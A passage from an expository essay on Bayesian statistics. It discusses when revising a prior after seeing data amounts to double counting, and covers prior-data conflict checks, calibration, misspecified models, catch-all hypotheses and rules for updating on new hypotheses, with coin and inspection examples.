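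The hierarchical method avoids this problem only if the reasoner chooses its hyperprior without using the data. If it picks a hyperprior to suit the results, the same problem arises with the hyperprior. The hyperprior often matters less than the prior below it, since many groups together can provide good evidence about A. With only one group, the hyperprior can matter as much as the observation.

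## Revising a prior because its conclusions look wrong

Empirical Bayes follows a procedure that the analyst could have written down before seeing the data. Many revisions are less orderly. An analyst chooses a prior, conditions on the data, and then changes the prior only because the posterior looks absurd. Whether that is a good reason depends on what made the posterior look absurd.

### Reflective equilibrium

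In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that we justify rules of inference and particular inferences by adjusting them to fit each other. We amend a rule if it leads to an inference we refuse to accept, and we give up an inference if it breaks a rule we refuse to amend. John Rawls applied this method to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called its end point reflective equilibrium. Suppose someone believes the right act is always the one that produces the most happiness, then realises that this could require punishing an innocent person to calm a mob. They can revise the principle or accept that the punishment would be right, and they reach equilibrium when no such conflicts remain.

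For a Bayesian, the prior serves as the general rule, and the particular judgments are about which posteriors would be acceptable on which evidence. Suppose the coin reasoner judges that it should give type A a probability of 0.9 after one head and 0.1 after one tail. Each judgment implies a prior, which the reasoner can find by running Bayes' rule backwards. A probability of 0.9 is odds of 9 to 1, and a head favours A by 3 to 1, so the prior odds must have been 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75. By the same reasoning, 0.1 after a tail implies a prior of 0.25. The two judgments are inconsistent because they imply different priors. Posteriors of 0.75 after a head and 0.25 after a tail would be consistent, since both imply a prior of 0.5.

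Leonard Savage, a founder of Bayesian decision theory, apparently thought of priors in much this way. According to a reader of the blogger dynomight's post *Good if make prior after data instead of before*, who cites Ken Binmore, Savage would write down a posterior for every possible piece of evidence, look for inconsistencies, and adjust the posteriors until removing the evidence from each one gave the same prior.

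This kind of equilibrium guarantees only that a reasoner's opinions fit together. A reasoner that has seen the data can easily reach equilibrium by picking the posterior it wants and working back to a prior that produces that posterior. So it matters whether the reasoner makes its judgments before or after it sees the data.

### Imaginary results

The statistician I. J. Good proposed revising the prior before seeing the data. In his "device of imaginary results", which the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo describes in *Can You Change Your Bayesian Prior?*, the analyst imagines every result the experiment could produce and chooses a prior that would be tolerable whichever one occurred.

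Suppose the coin reasoner imagines twenty heads in a row and judges that it would then be evenly divided between type A and a two-headed coin. Type A produces twenty heads with probability 0.75²⁰, or about 0.0032, and a two-headed coin produces them with certainty. The prior for a two-headed coin must therefore be about 0.0032 times the prior for type A, which makes it roughly 1 in 630. The reasoner can then test this prior by imagining only ten heads, after which the two-headed coin would have a probability of about 5 per cent. If that seems much too low, the reasoner has to change its judgment about either twenty heads or ten. It cannot be counting a toss twice, because no coin has been tossed yet.

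The obvious drawback is the labour, since even twenty tosses can come out in more than a million sequences, and few real experiments are that simple. Good conceded in 1971 that an analyst may change a prior in the light of actual results, but said that this called for "rationality of type II", his name for rationality that takes into account the time and effort that thinking requires. On this view, seeing the data may lead the analyst to a case that they would have considered in advance with unlimited time. The revised prior should then be the one that they would have chosen on imagining that result. This standard is hard to meet for someone who already knows what happened.

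### Senn's dilemma

The statistician Stephen Senn thinks that a strict Bayesian cannot allow a prior to be revised when its conclusions look wrong. As Mayo quotes him, analysts who cannot revise their priors are stuck with ones they now think wrong, but if they can revise them, it is unclear what prior information the original priors carried.

In *You May Believe You Are a Bayesian But You Are Probably Wrong*, Senn (2012) proposes a test: no possible results would make a true Bayesian want to change the prior. Suppose an analyst would keep a prior if a coin landed heads but replace it if the coin landed tails. The prior is the same in both cases, so if tails would show that it was wrong, it would also be wrong after heads, when the analyst would keep it. Senn concludes that under strict Bayesian theory, an analyst may not check a model at all.

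Senn accepts informal judgment as inescapable, but he objects when people credit the formal theory with results that informal judgment rescued. One of his examples is a paper that compared thirteen priors for how much a treatment's effect varies from trial to trial. He argues that none could have expressed what the paper's authors believed, because all thirteen ignored the size of the effect, and a large effect is likely to vary more than a small one.

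Mayo collects several other answers. Dennis Lindley said he would modify a prior that led to an unacceptable posterior. Henry Kyburg held that people cannot be mistaken about their own subjective priors except through a logical error, and he thought this a serious fault in subjective priors. David Cox saw nothing intrinsically inconsistent in changing a prior because of the data, but warned that analysts can make even very surprising effects seem plausible after seeing the data. Fuchs and Schack (2011) support the first part of Cox's view by arguing in *Bayesian Conditioning, the Reflection Principle, and Quantum Decoherence* that coherence alone does not force an agent to update by conditioning.

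James Berger remarked that statisticians usually question an expert about the prior after the expert has seen the data. Mayo asked how such a prior could hold any information independent of the data, and what would stop an analyst from choosing a prior to get the posterior they wanted. One reader replied that people revise the premises of deductive arguments without giving up deduction. Mayo answered that circular arguments are deductively valid too. But they give no reason to believe their conclusions, and a prior chosen to produce a particular posterior has the same fault.

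Mayo's answer is right about priors chosen for that purpose. But changing a prior does not show that it had no information behind it, because the analyst might have had real information and expressed it badly.

### Misreported beliefs and changed beliefs

In the discussion under Gelman (2012), *Philosophy of Bayesian statistics my reactions to Senn*, a reader knows that his car is longer than he is and shorter than his 20-foot garage. He proposes a bell curve centred on 13 feet, with a standard deviation of 7, as his prior for the car's length. Another reader points out that this curve puts about 30 per cent of its probability on lengths that the owner knows to be impossible. The owner can correct the curve without measuring the car, because it did not match what he already believed.

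Now suppose the owner does measure the car, gets a posterior that extends well past 20 feet, and only then notices the problem. He noticed the mistake because of the measurement, but his reason for correcting it is the garage, which is as independent of the measurement as the supplier's label was of the toss.

In a comment under *Can You Change Your Bayesian Prior?*, Andrew Gelman says he treats any model as a placeholder. If some of its conclusions make no sense, the analyst must have information that the model left out, and should add it and start again. Gelman agrees with Senn that nobody can write down a complete subjective prior. If people could, he says, they could just as well look at the data and write down their posteriors. He rejects the doctrine that no one can refute a prior because, by definition, it represents its owner's beliefs.

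If the owner had no view about cars longer than 20 feet until he saw the measurement, and then decided he had always thought them unlikely, he has changed his beliefs rather than corrected a report of them. The two can feel alike to him, because people remember their earlier opinions poorly once they know how things turned out. Evidence from before the data helps to tell them apart, such as a note, a bet, or a checkable fact like the length of a garage.

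### Are there aliens on Earth?

Dynomight accepts that changing a prior because of the data is double counting in textbook cases, but argues that refusing to do so in real problems often gives bad results. The main example starts with a prior of 50 per cent that there are aliens on Earth. The evidence is grainy videos and pilots' reports of objects that seem to move in impossible ways. This evidence would be odd if there were no aliens, but also if there were, because nobody gets a clear picture or finds debris. Dynomight therefore treats it as equally probable either way, so the posterior is still 50 per cent, which dynomight thinks is insane.

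The second attempt divides each hypothesis in two.

| Possibility | Prior | Fits the evidence? | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aliens, and people rarely imagine evidence | 41% | No | 0% |
| No aliens, and people often imagine evidence | 9% | Yes | 90% |
| Aliens that leave obvious evidence | 49% | No | 0% |
| Aliens that only ever allow confusing glimpses | 1% | Yes, equally well | 10% |

The prior probability of aliens is still 50 per cent, but the posterior is now 10 per cent. Only one fiftieth of the prior probability of aliens is on a kind that fits the evidence, compared with nine fiftieths of the prior probability of no aliens. The evidence is therefore nine times as probable without aliens as with them. The first analysis wrongly treated these two likelihoods as equal.

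Dynomight would never have thought of these four cases without seeing the evidence. He advises using the data to find out which categories matter, then asking how probable one would have considered each category before seeing the data. This is Good's device, except that the imagining is done after seeing the data.

A critical reader replied that Dynomight had not changed the prior for aliens but had expanded the model, which statisticians have many established ways of doing. The reader also objected to picking a single model after seeing the data. If someone could list every model they might have built, picking one would amount to giving it a probability of 1 and the rest zero, which the reader called "a rather extreme version of double-counting". The reader added that such methods look good in examples where everyone already knows the sensible answer, but make the error worse when the data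 are misleading. Dynomight answered that the post was meant to explain existing ideas without technical language, not to endorse double counting or recommend ignoring the problem.

Dividing a hypothesis into cases does not by itself count the evidence twice. If dynomight would have given the figures 41, 9, 49 and 1 beforehand, conditioning on them uses the evidence once. The critic's worry about choosing one model is harder to answer, because other divisions were available. Another reader, with experience of the cameras involved, argued that one well-known video is consistent with a balloon drifting in the wind. On this account, the object only seems fast because a moving aircraft filmed it through a narrow lens against a background more than three times as far away. If all the evidence were like that, it would fit a world without aliens equally well whether people often or seldom imagine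 things. The same four priors would then give aliens a probability of 1/51, or about 2 per cent.

### Remedies

The critic's preferred remedy is to split the data, explore one part freely, and save the rest for the analysis. This works well when the data are plentiful and the parts are independent, though it leaves less data for the final analysis. It would help little in the aliens example, because anyone who knows one half of the sightings can roughly guess the other half.

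Model averaging keeps several models and weights each by its posterior probability. Averaging dynomight's two analyses would make little sense, because the first contains a mistake. Averaging the two versions of the second analysis is more reasonable. Suppose each version starts with a weight of one half, and every case that fits the evidence fits it equally well. The evidence is then about five times as probable under the version with balloons as under the other, so the version with balloons gets most of the weight, and the averaged probability of aliens is about 3.3 per cent. This average accounts for these two versions but not for any that nobody thought of.

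In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, Gelman and Shalizi (2010) would rather build one larger model that contains the rival theories as special cases than give each theory a probability. For example, one theory of voting says that people choose the party closest to their own views, and another says that they choose one that leans firmly in their direction. Gelman and Shalizi would use a model in which voters care about both.

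A sensitivity analysis repeats the calculation with a range of reasonable priors. In the four-way analysis, the posterior for aliens is the prior for elusive aliens divided by the sum of that prior and the prior for people who imagine evidence. If the prior for elusive aliens could be anywhere from 1 to 5 per cent and the prior for people who imagine evidence anywhere from 5 to 20 per cent, the posterior could be anywhere from 5 to 50 per cent. The original 50 per cent prior for aliens no longer affects the result, which depends only on two small numbers that dynomight chose after seeing the evidence. A reader who distrusts those numbers can at least see which values would give a different answer.

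None of these remedies addresses bias in when people revisit their priors. Suppose the coin reasoner would accept its posterior of 0.75 for type A after a head, but after a tail would find 0.25 suspiciously low, decide that its prior should have been 0.75, and end at 0.5. Either outcome might look reasonable to someone who saw only that one. But the reasoner thinks heads and tails are equally likely, so before the toss its expected future probability for type A is 0.625, while its present probability is 0.5. The two would be equal if it simply conditioned on the result of the toss.

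The reasoner can therefore usefully ask whether it would have scrutinized its prior in the same way after the opposite result. If it would have settled on 0.75 after either result, the toss did not influence the choice. If it would have reconsidered the prior only after a tail, the revision is partly a response to the tail.

The same point applies to priors that pass the check. In the discussion under *Can You Change Your Bayesian Prior?*, Senn notes that an analyst who checks a prior and keeps it reports the posterior as though no result could have led to a change. That posterior is too confident. In *Error and Inference*, a review of the book of that name, Christian Robert describes a similar problem in searches through large numbers of models, where each step depends on which models the data have already ruled out. Senn says that other statisticians increasingly accept that they must report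 how they searched and widen their margins of error to match. Evans suggests choosing the checks before seeing the data and carrying out only those.

### Checking a prior against the data

Formal checks use a calculation instead of a feeling that the posterior looks wrong. In 1980 the statistician George Box proposed comparing the data with what the whole model, including the prior, would have predicted before any data arrived. If the model gave such data a very low probability, some part of the model is probably wrong.

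Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, distinguish two possible faults. The data may be surprising under every hypothesis in the model, in which case the analyst needs different hypotheses. Or some hypotheses may fit the data well but have very little prior probability, which they call prior-data conflict. In one of their examples, each of ten trials has the same unknown chance of success, and the prior puts most of its weight on chances below one half, with an average of 0.2. They calculate how probable each possible number of successes is under the prior, then add up the probabilities that are no greater than that of the number observed. A very small total is a sign of conflict. The total is 0.737 for one success and 0.000117 for nine.

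Conditioning on the nine successes anyway gives an average chance of 0.4, which fits neither the prior nor the data well. With 900 successes in 1,000 trials, the average would be 0.88 and the conflict would hardly matter. Evans and Moshonov do not say that an analyst must give up a prior that fails. Someone who sincerely holds it may keep it, but other people who use the results should know that it failed. A prior can also pass because it is vague. One that makes every chance equally probable also makes every number of successes equally probable, so no result in this example could conflict with it.

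Gelman and Shalizi recommend posterior predictive checks. The analyst conditions on the data, draws hypotheses from the posterior, uses each to simulate a new data set of the same size, and sees whether the real data look unusual compared with the simulated ones. In a study of American voting, their first model assumed that income had the same effect in every state, and graphs of the survey results showed that it did not fit. When they let the effect vary by state, they found that rich and poor voters differed much more in how they voted in Mississippi than in Connecticut. They found this by checking the model, without calculating the probability that either version was true.

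Gelman and Shalizi treat the prior as another testable assumption, not as a belief. Most statisticians are sure that their models are false, so their real degree of belief in everything a model covers would be zero. The prior is still useful because it makes estimates less sensitive to chance features of the data. This view avoids Senn's dilemma, but the posterior no longer measures how strongly anyone should believe the conclusion.

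Posterior checks use the same data to fit the model and to test it. Suppose the prior for an effect is a bell curve centred on zero with variance 1, and a measurement with error variance 1 gives 4. Before the measurement, the probability of a result of at least 4 was 0.2 per cent under the model. After conditioning, the posterior is centred on 2, and the probability that a repeat measurement would be at least 4 is 5.1 per cent. The result now looks much less surprising because it has already shifted the model's predictions towards 4.

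Evans counts this as a double use of the data, because the analyst compares a feature of the data with a model already fitted to that feature. To avoid this, he divides the information into parts and uses each for a different purpose. If the chance of success in the ten trials is constant, the order of the successes carries no information about its value, so the order can be used to test whether the chance really was constant. Five successes followed by five failures would cast doubt on that. He tests the prior by comparing the number of successes with what the prior predicted, and he uses the posterior to draw conclusions. Gelman and Shalizi acknowledge a dispute over whether posterior checks are too weak, but point out that everyone in the dispute wants a way to reject a model without first having a replacement.

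Using the data twice in this check makes it too lenient, but does not make anyone overconfident about the effect. Overconfidence from counting the same evidence twice can arise in the next step, when the analyst chooses a new prior and analyses the same data again. After nine successes in ten trials, an analyst might replace the failed prior with its mirror image, which has an average of 0.8. The posterior average is then 0.83, almost the same as with a prior that makes every chance equally probable, but the standard deviation is about 40 per cent smaller. The only basis for this extra confidence is the nine successes, which have now been counted twice. After a failed check, moving to a vaguer prior is much safer than moving to a confident one that agrees with the data. Nott, Seah and colleagues (2021), in *Using Prior Expansions for Prior-Data Conflict Checking*, embed the original prior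 in a larger family, which can help to identify the kind of conflict.

### A forecaster certain of its own calibration

Gelman and Shalizi compare an analyst using Bayesian methods to an employer with an agent. The agent, which software now often approximates, has a prior and a likelihood, and learns only by conditioning. It is certain that the truth is among its hypotheses. The analyst doesn't share that certainty and has to check the agent's work from outside. A theorem from 1982 explains why the agent could not check its own work.

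In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid considers a forecaster who gives a probability of rain for the next day, every day, and always learns whether it rained. The forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30 per cent of the days given a 30 per cent probability of rain, and likewise for other probabilities. Dawid lets anyone test the forecasts on any set of days, as long as they decide whether to include each day before its weather is known. His theorem states that a coherent forecaster assigns probability 1 to the claim that, if the set grows without limit, the gap between the proportion of rainy days in it and the average forecast for those days shrinks to zero.

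The reason is that each forecast already takes account of everything the forecaster knows, including its past errors. The forecaster therefore expects each new error to be zero on average, and expects the errors to cancel out in the long run. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, likewise find that forecasters who learn every outcome always expect to be calibrated, while other forecasters expect this only under further conditions.

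Now suppose that it rained on only 200 of the first 1,000 days to which the forecaster gave a 30 per cent chance of rain. By its own probabilities, the chance of so few rainy days was less than one in a trillion. Dawid concludes that the forecaster would be incoherent if it started saying 20 per cent in place of 30, though the change would seem sensible. It already knew its record when it arrived at today's 30 per cent, so it would be giving two probabilities to the same event on the same information. To stay coherent, it must attribute its whole record to bad luck, however long the record grows.

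Dawid calls this a paradox because coherence requires forecasters to be surer of their own calibration than any realistic forecaster is. One reply is that the forecaster's prior was too narrow. For example, it might rain on half of all days in some place, but on 80 per cent of days that follow a wet day and 20 per cent of days that follow a dry one. A forecaster whose model treats the days as independent will settle on 50 per cent and look calibrated overall. Testing only the days after rain exposes the error. A forecaster whose prior had allowed for such patterns would have found this one by conditioning on the data.

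A wider prior helps with the patterns it includes, but the theorem applies to the wider prior as well. Oakes (1985) shows that for any forecasting system, some possible rule for generating the outcomes would leave it miscalibrated. For example, rain might fall with probability 0.8 whenever the system forecast a 30 per cent chance. So every coherent forecaster could face a track record that ought to reduce its confidence, but conditioning would never let it count that record as evidence against its own prior.

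Such a record is a better reason for revision than a posterior that merely looks odd, because the forecaster committed to each probability before it knew the weather. The forecaster can also act on the record without counting it twice, as long as it does not build a new prior around the 20 per cent figure and then condition that prior on the same 1,000 days.

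## Hypotheses the prior left out

A wider prior would have let the weather forecaster learn from more kinds of error, but every prior leaves something out. Suppose a reasoner is about to watch a long series of tosses of a fair coin. It considers only two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 2/3 and that it is 1/3, and gives each a prior of 0.5.

### A fair coin that the reasoner cannot recognise

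Heads is twice as probable on the 2/3 hypothesis as on the 1/3 hypothesis, and for tails it is the other way round. Each head therefore doubles the odds on 2/3 and each tail halves them:

odds on 2/3 = 2^(heads − tails)

A reasoner might consider only two hypotheses about a coin, that its chance of heads is 2/3 or that it is 1/3, and start with equal odds on each, when the coin is actually fair. Once heads lead tails by ten, the reasoner favours 2/3 by 1,024 to 1. But with a fair coin, the lead is certain to pass any level in either direction again and again, so the reasoner will later be just as sure of 1/3. After 1,000 tosses, there is a better than three in four chance that it is more than 99.9 per cent sure of one of its two false hypotheses.

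Statisticians call a model misspecified if it contains no true hypothesis. The reasoner's beliefs wander only because its two hypotheses are equally far from the truth. If the coin landed heads 55 per cent of the time, the lead of heads over tails would tend to grow, and the reasoner would become permanently convinced of 2/3. With the fair coin, conditioning loses its usual advantages, because a reasoner that ignored the tosses and stayed at even odds between the hypotheses would always give heads the correct probability of 0.5. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2025) prove more generally in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* that other ways of updating can outperform Bayes' rule when the model is misspecified.

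If the prior had included the fair coin, the tosses would soon have identified it. Starting from a probability of one in a thousand, "fair" would have risen to 27 per cent after 100 evenly split tosses and 99 per cent after 200. But the prior left it out and, as with the two-headed coin, no amount of conditioning can add it.

The reasoner can still discover that something is wrong. On the 2/3 hypothesis, the chance of 50 or fewer heads in 100 tosses is less than one in 2,000, and on the 1/3 hypothesis the chance of 50 or more is equally small. As Arbital's *Strictly confused* explains, a reasoner can see that each of its hypotheses is predicting worse than it would if it were true, even if the reasoner has never considered a fair coin. Like the predictive checks described earlier, this shows that a hypothesis is missing but not which one.

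The reasoner can't avoid the problem by starting with every hypothesis, because no prior can include every possible truth, even in theory (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021, *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*). Weinstein (2012), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, imagines someone whose prior covers every fixed chance of heads. This person can learn from a long run of heads, but if the tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails, they become more and more confident that the coin is fair and the tosses independent. They could add alternation to the prior, then the next pattern, and so on. Weinstein compares this to making a chess player settle a complete strategy before the first move.

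### Keeping some probability in reserve

In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony proposed adding a catch-all hypothesis, which states only that none of the reasoner's explicit hypotheses is true. John Earman later described new theories as "shaved off" from the catch-all. If the reasoner gives the catch-all a probability of 0.1 and then thinks of the hypothesis that the coin is fair, it can give "fair" 0.05 and leave 0.05 in the catch-all for later ideas, without changing its other probabilities.

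Earman was not satisfied with reserving probability for a catch-all hypothesis, partly because later theories get less and less of it. If the catch-all starts with a probability of 0.1 and each new theory takes half of what remains, the tenth theory starts at about one in ten thousand. A catch-all also makes no definite predictions. The reasoner cannot say how probable 50 heads would be if all its other hypotheses were false, so it cannot use the data to update the catch-all's probability.

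In *New theory about old evidence*, Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) deal with this by leaving the probabilities unspecified. In their example, a food inspector assumes that each dish has a 1 per cent chance of infection if the kitchen is clean and 20 per cent if it is unclean. She tests five dishes, and all are positive. The likelihood of this result is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, for a clean kitchen and 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, for an unclean one. With equal priors, she is now almost certain that the kitchen is unclean, but five positives would be very improbable even in an unclean kitchen. She realises that her test strips may be contaminated, which would make every test positive.

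In the "vocal" version of Wenmackers and Romeijn's method, the inspector uses one unknown quantity for the catch-all's prior and another for its likelihood. The unknowns appear in all her posteriors but cancel when she compares two explicit hypotheses. In the "silent" version, she leaves out the catch-all and treats every probability as conditional on one of her explicit hypotheses being true. Wenmackers and Romeijn recommend the silent version for ordinary work and the vocal version when a new hypothesis appears. The inspector then gives contamination the prior it would have had before the tests, scales down her other priors to make room, and conditions all three on the five results. If the three priors are equal, contamination comes out 3,125 times as probable as an unclean kitchen.

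They accept that these probabilities are only conditional. The inspector is 99.97 per cent sure of contamination *if* one of her three hypotheses is true, and the method does not give the probability that one of them is. In *Beliefs About the Unobserved*, de Canson (2020) denies that it is uniquely difficult to assign a probability to a catch-all. De Canson argues that a reasoner should include one whether or not it ever has a new idea, because it should never be certain about what it has not observed.

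### Preserving the old ratios

When the inspector added contamination to her hypotheses, she multiplied her other priors by the same factor, which kept the ratio between them unchanged. Economists call this reverse Bayesianism. Karni and Vierø derived it in *Reverse Bayesianism* (2013) from assumptions about how people's choices change as they become aware of new possibilities. Conditioning also preserves the ratios between the remaining possibilities when it removes others.

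Suppose heads lead by three when the coin reasoner first thinks of a fair coin. Its odds on 2/3 against 1/3 are 8 to 1. If it gives "fair" a probability of 0.1, it should give 2/3 a probability of 0.8 and 1/3 a probability of 0.1. The rule does not determine whether 0.1 was the right probability for "fair".

In *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, Schipper (2025) asks why a reasoner should keep the old ratios between its probabilities after finding that its list of possibilities was incomplete. Schipper names Anna Mahtani, and Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, among the critics of this rule, known as reverse Bayesianism. Mahtani's objection concerns descriptions that seem to pick out the same possibility until the reasoner thinks of a new one. For example, a reasoner knows of two types of coin, A and B, and gives each 0.5. As far as it knows, only type A favours heads, so it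 also gives 0.5 to "the coin favours heads". It then thinks of type C, which also favours heads, and gives it 0.2. If it keeps A and B equal, they get 0.4 each, and "favours heads" rises to 0.6, so its ratio to B changes. If it keeps "favours heads" equal to B, then B stays at 0.5 and A falls to 0.3. It cannot preserve both ratios, and the rule gives no reason to prefer one description to the other.

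Steele and Stefánsson object that a new idea can change the relative probabilities of the old hypotheses. Suppose it occurs to the reasoner for the first time that the shop might supply magicians. This seems likely because the shop is next to a theatre, and the reasoner believes that magicians mostly want coins that favour heads. It now has good reason to think type A more probable than type B. A defender can answer that becoming aware of the possibility left the ratio alone, and that the ratio changed only when the reasoner then took account of a fact about the theatre that it already knew but had not seen as relevant. This answer keeps the rule by applying it to the priors instead of to the reasoner's final beliefs. It does not help with Mahtani's kind of case, where the reasoner uses no such fact.

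Economists have also had to loosen the rule. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow a discovery to rule out possibilities the reasoner had taken seriously.

### Why coherence gives so little guidance

Pettigrew has argued that becoming aware of new hypotheses constrains beliefs much less tightly than new evidence does. The arguments that all support conditioning on new evidence lead to several different rules for new hypotheses, some too weak and some too strong.

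Dutch book arguments don't settle how much probability a reasoner should give a new hypothesis. Suppose that, before thinking of a fair coin, the reasoner gives the biases 2/3 and 1/3 a probability of 0.5 each and pays $50 for a ticket worth $100 if the bias is 2/3. It then thinks of the fair coin and changes its probabilities to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, as reverse Bayesianism permits. A bookmaker who foresaw this can buy the ticket back for $40 and make a certain $10. The reasoner can rule out such losses only by leaving its old probabilities unchanged and giving the fair coin zero, which is too strong a requirement. If the bookmaker has to be as unaware as the reasoner, nobody can plan the second trade, so any change is safe and the requirement is too weak. A reasoner that has given a catch-all hypothesis a definite probability can avoid the loss by taking the new hypothesis's probability from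 it, but the argument doesn't determine how much to take.

Expected accuracy also fails to justify adding the hypothesis that the coin is fair. The reasoner currently treats a fair coin as impossible, so it expects that giving "fair" any probability would make it less accurate. The same immodesty that protects a prior against specified rivals would prevent the reasoner from ever adopting a new hypothesis.

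### Old evidence and invented theories

If coherence does not fix the new hypothesis's probability, one might use the data that prompted the hypothesis to set it. In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour questioned whether such data can support a new theory at all. Astronomers had known about a small irregularity in Mercury's orbit for decades when Einstein's general theory of relativity explained it, and physicists took this as strong support for the theory. But conditioning on a known fact again changes nothing, as in the earlier example of the repeated head.

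Daniel Garber suggested that the reasoner learns that the theory implies or explains the fact, and conditions on that instead. Wenmackers and Romeijn sympathise, but point out that this assumes the theory already has a probability. Their inspector goes back to a prior from before the tests and updates from there. The five results support contamination because they were far more probable on that hypothesis than on the others, and she had not yet used them to compare it with any other.

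As with the supplier's label, she avoids counting the results twice if she takes the new prior from something independent of them, such as records of how often test strips are contaminated. The posterior depends heavily on that prior. If the prior for contamination is one in a thousand, the posterior is 86 per cent, but if it is one in a hundred thousand, the posterior is about 6 per cent.

A theory designed to fit the data is a harder case, because someone can always invent one that fits perfectly. Suppose a reasoner assigns a probability of 7/8 to a coin being fair and 1/8 to its catch-all. After six tosses, someone suggests that the coin was bound to produce exactly that sequence. The data have a probability of 1 under this hypothesis and 1/64 under the fair-coin hypothesis. If the reasoner moves half of the catch-all's probability to the new hypothesis, giving it a prior of 1/16, its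 posterior is 82 per cent.

Six tosses can come out in 64 ways, however, and the reasoner would have been equally willing to give 1/16 to whichever sequence occurred. Those 64 priors add up to 4, but probabilities can total at most 1. If the reasoner had divided its reserve of 1/8 equally among the 64 sequences before the tosses, each would have started at 1/512, and the one that occurred would have ended at 1/8. The group as a whole also started at 1/8, so the perfect fit would not have made it more probable. The data that inspired a theory can therefore support it, provided that its prior leaves room for the theories that other data would have inspired. The hypothesis of contaminated strips easily meets this condition, since an inspector could have listed it in advance alongside a few other faults.

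Sterkenburg and de Heide give an example of what can happen without such a restriction. A coin is fair, and the reasoner has adopted the hypothesis that it is. The reasoner then keeps adding new hypotheses, each of which fits all the tosses so far but is wrong about the next one. Each gets a smaller prior than the last because the reserve is shrinking. But every further toss halves the fair coin's likelihood, so a slightly longer wait before each addition makes up for the smaller prior. The reasoner's predictions therefore never settle on 0.5, although it has had the true hypothesis all along.

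Sterkenburg and de Heide propose that old evidence should not count for new hypotheses. The reasoner treats each new hypothesis as if it had predicted the past data exactly as well as the reasoner itself did, so the hypothesis starts with a posterior equal to its prior. They prove that, once someone has proposed the true hypothesis, the reasoner's probabilities for the next outcome converge to the true ones with probability 1.

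The drawback is that a good hypothesis proposed late gets no support from the evidence already collected. If the inspector's prior for contamination is one in a thousand, the five positive tests she already has will not raise it, and she would need five more positives to reach 76 per cent. This precaution seems reasonable for a reasoner that receives an endless supply of hypotheses from a source it cannot check, but an inspector with good records of contamination rates would be wasting evidence.

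### Switching priors after a surprise

*Modeling the Change of Paradigm* (Ortoleva, 2010) proposes a rule for a reasoner that has several priors available but works with only one. The reasoner gives each prior a weight, adopts the one with the most weight, and sets a probability threshold for surprise. When an event occurs, the reasoner conditions its current prior on it as usual if that prior gave the event a probability above the threshold. Otherwise, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule, adopts the prior that now has the most weight, and conditions that prior on the event.

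Suppose the threshold is 0.05. The reasoner gives its main prior a weight of 0.9 and a reserve prior 0.1. An event occurs that had a probability of 0.01 under the main prior and 0.5 under the reserve. The main prior's 0.01 is below the threshold, so the reasoner updates the weights:

main: 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009

reserve: 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05

The reserve prior's share is 0.05 / 0.059, or about 85 per cent. Under Ortoleva's rule, the reasoner switches completely to the reserve prior. A hierarchical reasoner would keep both priors, giving the reserve prior a weight of 85 per cent and the other 15 per cent.

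By switching, the reasoner therefore discards a 15 per cent chance that the main prior was right, just as the plug-in version of empirical Bayes treated the likelier box as certain. If a repeat of the event is independent and has the same probability under each prior, the switcher now gives it 0.5 and the hierarchical reasoner about 0.43. The relative difference was larger before the surprise, when the switcher gave the event 0.01 and the hierarchical reasoner 0.059, almost six times as much. The threshold also makes small differences matter too much. The switcher would have kept the main prior if it had given the event 0.051 and dropped it entirely if it had given 0.049, although the hierarchical weight on the reserve prior differs only between 52 and 53 per cent.

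Ortoleva gives several reasons why someone might still use one prior at a time. Working out the predictions of every available model can take a lot of computation. People may also prefer simple theories, and considering complicated ones can lead them to fit noise. The rule also covers events that the current prior gave zero probability, for which conditioning is undefined.

Weinstein shows that occasional switching exposes a reasoner to only small Dutch books. The guaranteed loss is at most the probability the reasoner initially gave to a switch, multiplied by its largest stake. In the example, a bookmaker could exploit the gap between 0.01 and 0.5 in the reasoner's probability for a repeat. On a $100 bet, the certain profit is 0.49 × 0.01 × $100, or 49 cents. A reasoner might well accept that risk to escape a bad prior.

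The bound is useful only if switches are rare, and Weinstein objects that Ortoleva's threshold does not ensure this. Every sequence of ten fair coin tosses has a probability of 1/1,024, well below 0.05, so a reasoner that applied the threshold to the exact sequence would be "surprised" whatever happened. It needs to choose in advance which results would make it switch, and keep their total probability small. For example, someone who thinks a coin has a fixed but unknown chance of heads, and considers every value of that chance equally likely, could plan to reconsider if the first twenty tosses strictly alternate, which has a probability of about one in two million. Weinstein also complains that Ortoleva's assumptions rule out almost no behaviour, because an analyst can choose the weights afterwards to fit nearly any pattern of switching.

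Picking a single prior can produce odd results even without a surprise. Schipper combines Ortoleva's rule with reverse Bayesianism in an example where a reasoner gives 90 per cent of its weight to a prior on which a claim is as likely to be true as false, and 10 per cent to one on which the claim is twice as likely to be true as false. The reasoner then becomes aware of a further distinction. The favoured prior can be extended to cover it in ten ways, each with a weight of 9 per cent. The rival has only one extension, which keeps the full 10 per cent. That extension now has the most weight, so the reasoner adopts it despite having learned nothing about the claim. Schipper suggests that new ideas might shake a person's confidence in their prior in this way. But the switch depends on how many extensions the favoured prior's weight is divided among, and a weighted average over all eleven extensions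 would leave the reasoner's probability for the claim unchanged at about 0.52.

### Updating on a comparison

Sometimes a reasoner has all the relevant hypotheses but no account of where its information came from. Suppose it gives coin types A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and an expert unexpectedly remarks that A is at least as likely as C. To condition on the remark, the reasoner would need to know how likely the expert was to make it under each hypothesis.

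Zhao's *Pseudo-Bayesian updating* gives a rule that doesn't need these likelihoods. In its conservative form, the reasoner moves just enough probability from C to A to make the two equal and leaves B alone, so A, B and C get 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. If the reasoner already agreed with the remark, it would change nothing. When the reasoner learns that an event has definitely occurred, the rule gives the same answer as conditioning.

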